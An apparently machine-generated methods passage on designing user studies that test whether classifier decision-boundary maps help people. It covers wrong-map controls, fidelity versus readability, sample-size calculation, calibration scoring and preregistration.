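The wrong map must give different answers from the right one on enough of the questions. Two ResNet-18 networks trained from different starting weights gave the same label to 96% of test images, so on average fewer than one in 20 random questions would distinguish their maps. Experimenters could draw half of the questions from inputs on which the two models disagree. During training, participants should see the real classifier's labels, some of which will contradict the wrong map. Experimenters can then ask whether the map belonged to this classifier, to measure whether participants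 noticed. They may notice less often when the wrong map fits their expectations. Chen and colleagues showed people identical predictions with different features highlighted. Among those who considered education more important than age, agreement was 91% with education highlighted and 84% with age highlighted.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a similar test of written explanations, in which some judges' explanations were swapped for ones written for a different case. Accuracy was 45% without an explanation, 48% with the right one and 46% with the wrong one, and these differences could be chance. Confidence was slightly higher with either explanation. The judges were language models, so the result is a reason to run the test on people but not evidence of how people would do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for participants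 can bypass the explanation. If a model works out the classifier's rule from the examples, its score is unrelated to how well a person reads the picture.

### Crossing fidelity with readability

A picture can fail because it misrepresents the classifier or because people cannot read it. An experiment can separate these causes by testing pictures with each combination of high or low fidelity and high or low readability.

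To vary fidelity, experimenters can move the boundaries on a map until a chosen share of test inputs lies in the wrong zone, while keeping the colours and general look the same. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, with 200 people and a simulated classifier of curves. A highlight was meant to show which part of each curve determined its label, and they shifted it to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct part. To vary readability, experimenters could give a clear version of a map a line along each boundary and a name in each zone, and give an unclear version similar colours and a separate legend. Every pixel must have the same label in both versions.

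A simple model shows what to expect. With two labels, let a be the share of test inputs for which the map agrees with the classifier, and r the chance that a participant reads the map's label for an input correctly. A participant who always follows the map matches the classifier by reading a correct label correctly or by misreading a wrong one, so the expected score is

r·a + (1 − r)·(1 − a)

| | Clear version (r = 0.8) | Unclear version (r = 0.6) |
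|---|---|---|
| Map agrees on 95% of inputs | 77% | 59% |
| Map agrees on 70% of inputs | 62% | 54% |

Higher fidelity adds 15 points when the map is clear but only 5 when it is unclear, so an experiment that tested fidelity only on unclear maps could wrongly suggest that it hardly matters. Real people may not follow the map so mechanically. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, scores fell from 69% to 54% as the correctness of the explanations fell from 100% to 70%, then barely changed when correctness fell further to 55%. Every group had an explanation, so a group without a picture would be needed to tell whether poor explanations were uninformative or distracting.

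### Synthetic classifiers and real ones

Baer and colleagues wrote their own rule to serve as the classifier, which labelled a curve by whether it had a peak or a valley in a certain stretch. Experimenters who write the rule know the correct answer to every question. They can also choose rules for which some pictures should help more than others. An averaged contour chart should be useless for a rule that depends on the sign of x₁·x₂·x₃, while a chart that lets the user change x₃ should help. A slice through the centre should reveal a spherical boundary that a projection hides. If a picture helped equally with every rule, including rules it cannot show, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as the extra time.

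The simulated classifier was always right, so people who understood it also understood the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the classifier and of the explanation separately. The simplest way to do this is to use the lender's two thresholds of 8 and 10, because the experimenter then knows exactly which applicants the classifier gets wrong.

Experiments also need real classifiers, since invented boundaries may be neater than the ones that training produces. Experimenters can find a real model's label for any input by running it, but they know the correct label only for data that someone has labelled. They should use several datasets and train several models on each, because an experiment with one model and one map cannot show whether the benefit comes from the method or from a map that happened to be good.

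### How many people

Suppose people without a picture get 60% of questions right, and an improvement to 70% would be worth having. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the picture makes no difference, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The required sample is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 independent answers per group.

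Twenty answers from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies the same correction to ten electrodes in one patient. With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs 353 × 2.9, or about 1,024 answers, from 52 people. Five groups (right map, wrong map, examples, table and nothing) need 260 people.

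The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and the number of people needed is sensitive to it. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations within groups of students are between 0 and 0.2. The spread of scores in Baer and colleagues' experiment implies correlations of about 0.01 and 0.02 for the two least correct explanations, 0.09 for the 85% version and 0.22 for the fully correct one. At 0.22, each group needs 92 people. A good picture may itself raise the correlation, because some people learn to read it and others never do. In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near 50%, the score expected from guessing. Researchers should therefore report how many people succeeded as well as the average.

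More questions per person help only a little. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.1, each group still needs 44 people, and it would need 36 even with an unlimited number. Other choices add people:

- Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes 213 people per group.
- Comparing the right map with each of the other four groups, and dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among the four comparisons, takes 73 people per group.
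- If the task is choosing between models and each person judges only five pairs, each group needs 99 people.
- Detecting that fidelity matters 10 points more on clear maps than on unclear ones, as in the table, takes about 103 people for each of the four combinations.

Naqvi and colleagues advise planning a study to detect the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and treating published effects as upper limits because striking results are more likely to be published. A pilot can show how much scores vary and whether the questions are too easy, but it is too small to estimate the effect. Easy questions leave little room for improvement. In one of Geng and colleagues' tasks, people already got 84% to 92% right without an explanation.

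### Novices, practitioners and training time

Novices are easier to recruit, but people who train classifiers professionally are more likely to use these pictures. The two groups may make different mistakes, so experimenters should analyse their results separately. A novice may not know that distances on a t-SNE chart are unreliable, while a practitioner may know this and still read too much into a familiar kind of chart. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews evidence that data scientists, like lay people, misread explanations, so experimenters cannot assume that expertise prevents mistakes.

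If recruiting 52 practitioners per group is impossible, each can take part in more than one condition. In *CoAX* (2026), participants predicted a model's label without an explanation and then, in some conditions, again with one. The second answer could improve because they had thought about the input twice. It would be safer to show each practitioner one classifier with the picture and a different classifier without it, and to vary which comes first.

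Participants also need time to learn the picture. Baer and colleagues gave 20 practice questions with feedback before 20 test questions without it. Only the group with fully correct explanations rose above chance during practice, and it did so by the seventh question. *Sparks of Explainability* describes three rounds of training, each with a short test, so the results show how fast people learn. If people with a map do as well after five examples as the others do after 15, the map is useful even if everyone ends up at the same level. All groups should have the same total time and a short tutorial on reading what they will see. Baer and colleagues excluded people who twice failed a check of the instructions before assigning anyone to a group. Exclusions after assignment could leave one group with more able people than another.

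A newer problem with online recruitment is that an AI agent may be answering the questions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of people on Prolific, a recruitment site, passed a video attention check, but only 17% of AI agents did. Such checks may become less effective as agents improve, as *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns in its title. Repeating part of the experiment in a laboratory would show whether the online results hold.

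### Questions about inputs the picture leaves out

Test questions should include inputs that lie off the displayed plane or surface. For example, someone shown the lender's chart for applicants with no repaid loans may apply it to applicants who have repaid two. This mistake is likely, because *Explanation Navigator* cites studies in which people generalised from an explanation of one prediction to the whole model.

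Experimenters should let participants answer "the picture does not show this" and score that answer separately. They should also report separate scores for inputs near the map's surface and far from it, because the overall average depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a map raises accuracy by 20 points near its surface and lowers it by 5 points elsewhere. If half the questions concern inputs near the surface, the average gain is 7.5 points. If only a tenth of the inputs that people meet in practice lie there, the map lowers their average accuracy by 2.5 points. The mixture of questions should therefore match the intended use, or the researchers should reweight the results.

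### Confidence

A participant who trusts a wrong picture may do more damage than one who knows they are guessing. After each answer, participants should therefore give the probability that it is right, from 50% to 100% when there are two labels. The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always says 90% scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Someone equally accurate who always says 60% scores 0.24. The overconfident person would have scored better by always saying 50%, which gives 0.25.

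General ratings at the end of the session cannot replace this. In the two groups that Baer and colleagues gave the least correct explanations, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their accuracy was barely above chance. Ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who predicted well.

### Results that would count against the pictures

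Researchers should register the main task, the number of participants, the exclusion rules and the analysis before collecting data, as Baer and colleagues did. They should also register the projection method, its settings and the random seed. Otherwise they could draw many maps and test only the most attractive one, much as some analysts adjust t-SNE until the groups separate.

The plan should also name the results that would count as failure, since a difference that is not statistically significant does not show that the picture is useless. Baer and colleagues set a margin of 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 questions, and tested whether they could rule out a larger difference. With 52 people per group, an observed gain of 4 points or less would rule out a true gain of 10 at the usual 5% level. The following results would also count against a picture:

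- Nearest examples or an accuracy table do just as well in the same time. The picture may then be accurate and readable, but nobody needs it for that task.
- People with the wrong map match the real classifier as often as people with the right one on questions where the two models disagree. Any gain over the group without a picture would then come from something other than the map's content.
- Accuracy rises near the displayed surface but falls by more elsewhere, after weighting for the inputs that people will meet.
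- Confidence rises while accuracy does not, so the Brier score gets worse.

Each of these results would count against only one picture for one task. A map that fails to help people change a predicted label might still help them choose a model. A failure among novices after 20 minutes would also be weak evidence about analysts who use the same kind of map every week. To test whether the map helps those analysts, researchers would need to study a group of practitioners over several sessions and decide before the first session how small a benefit would still matter.
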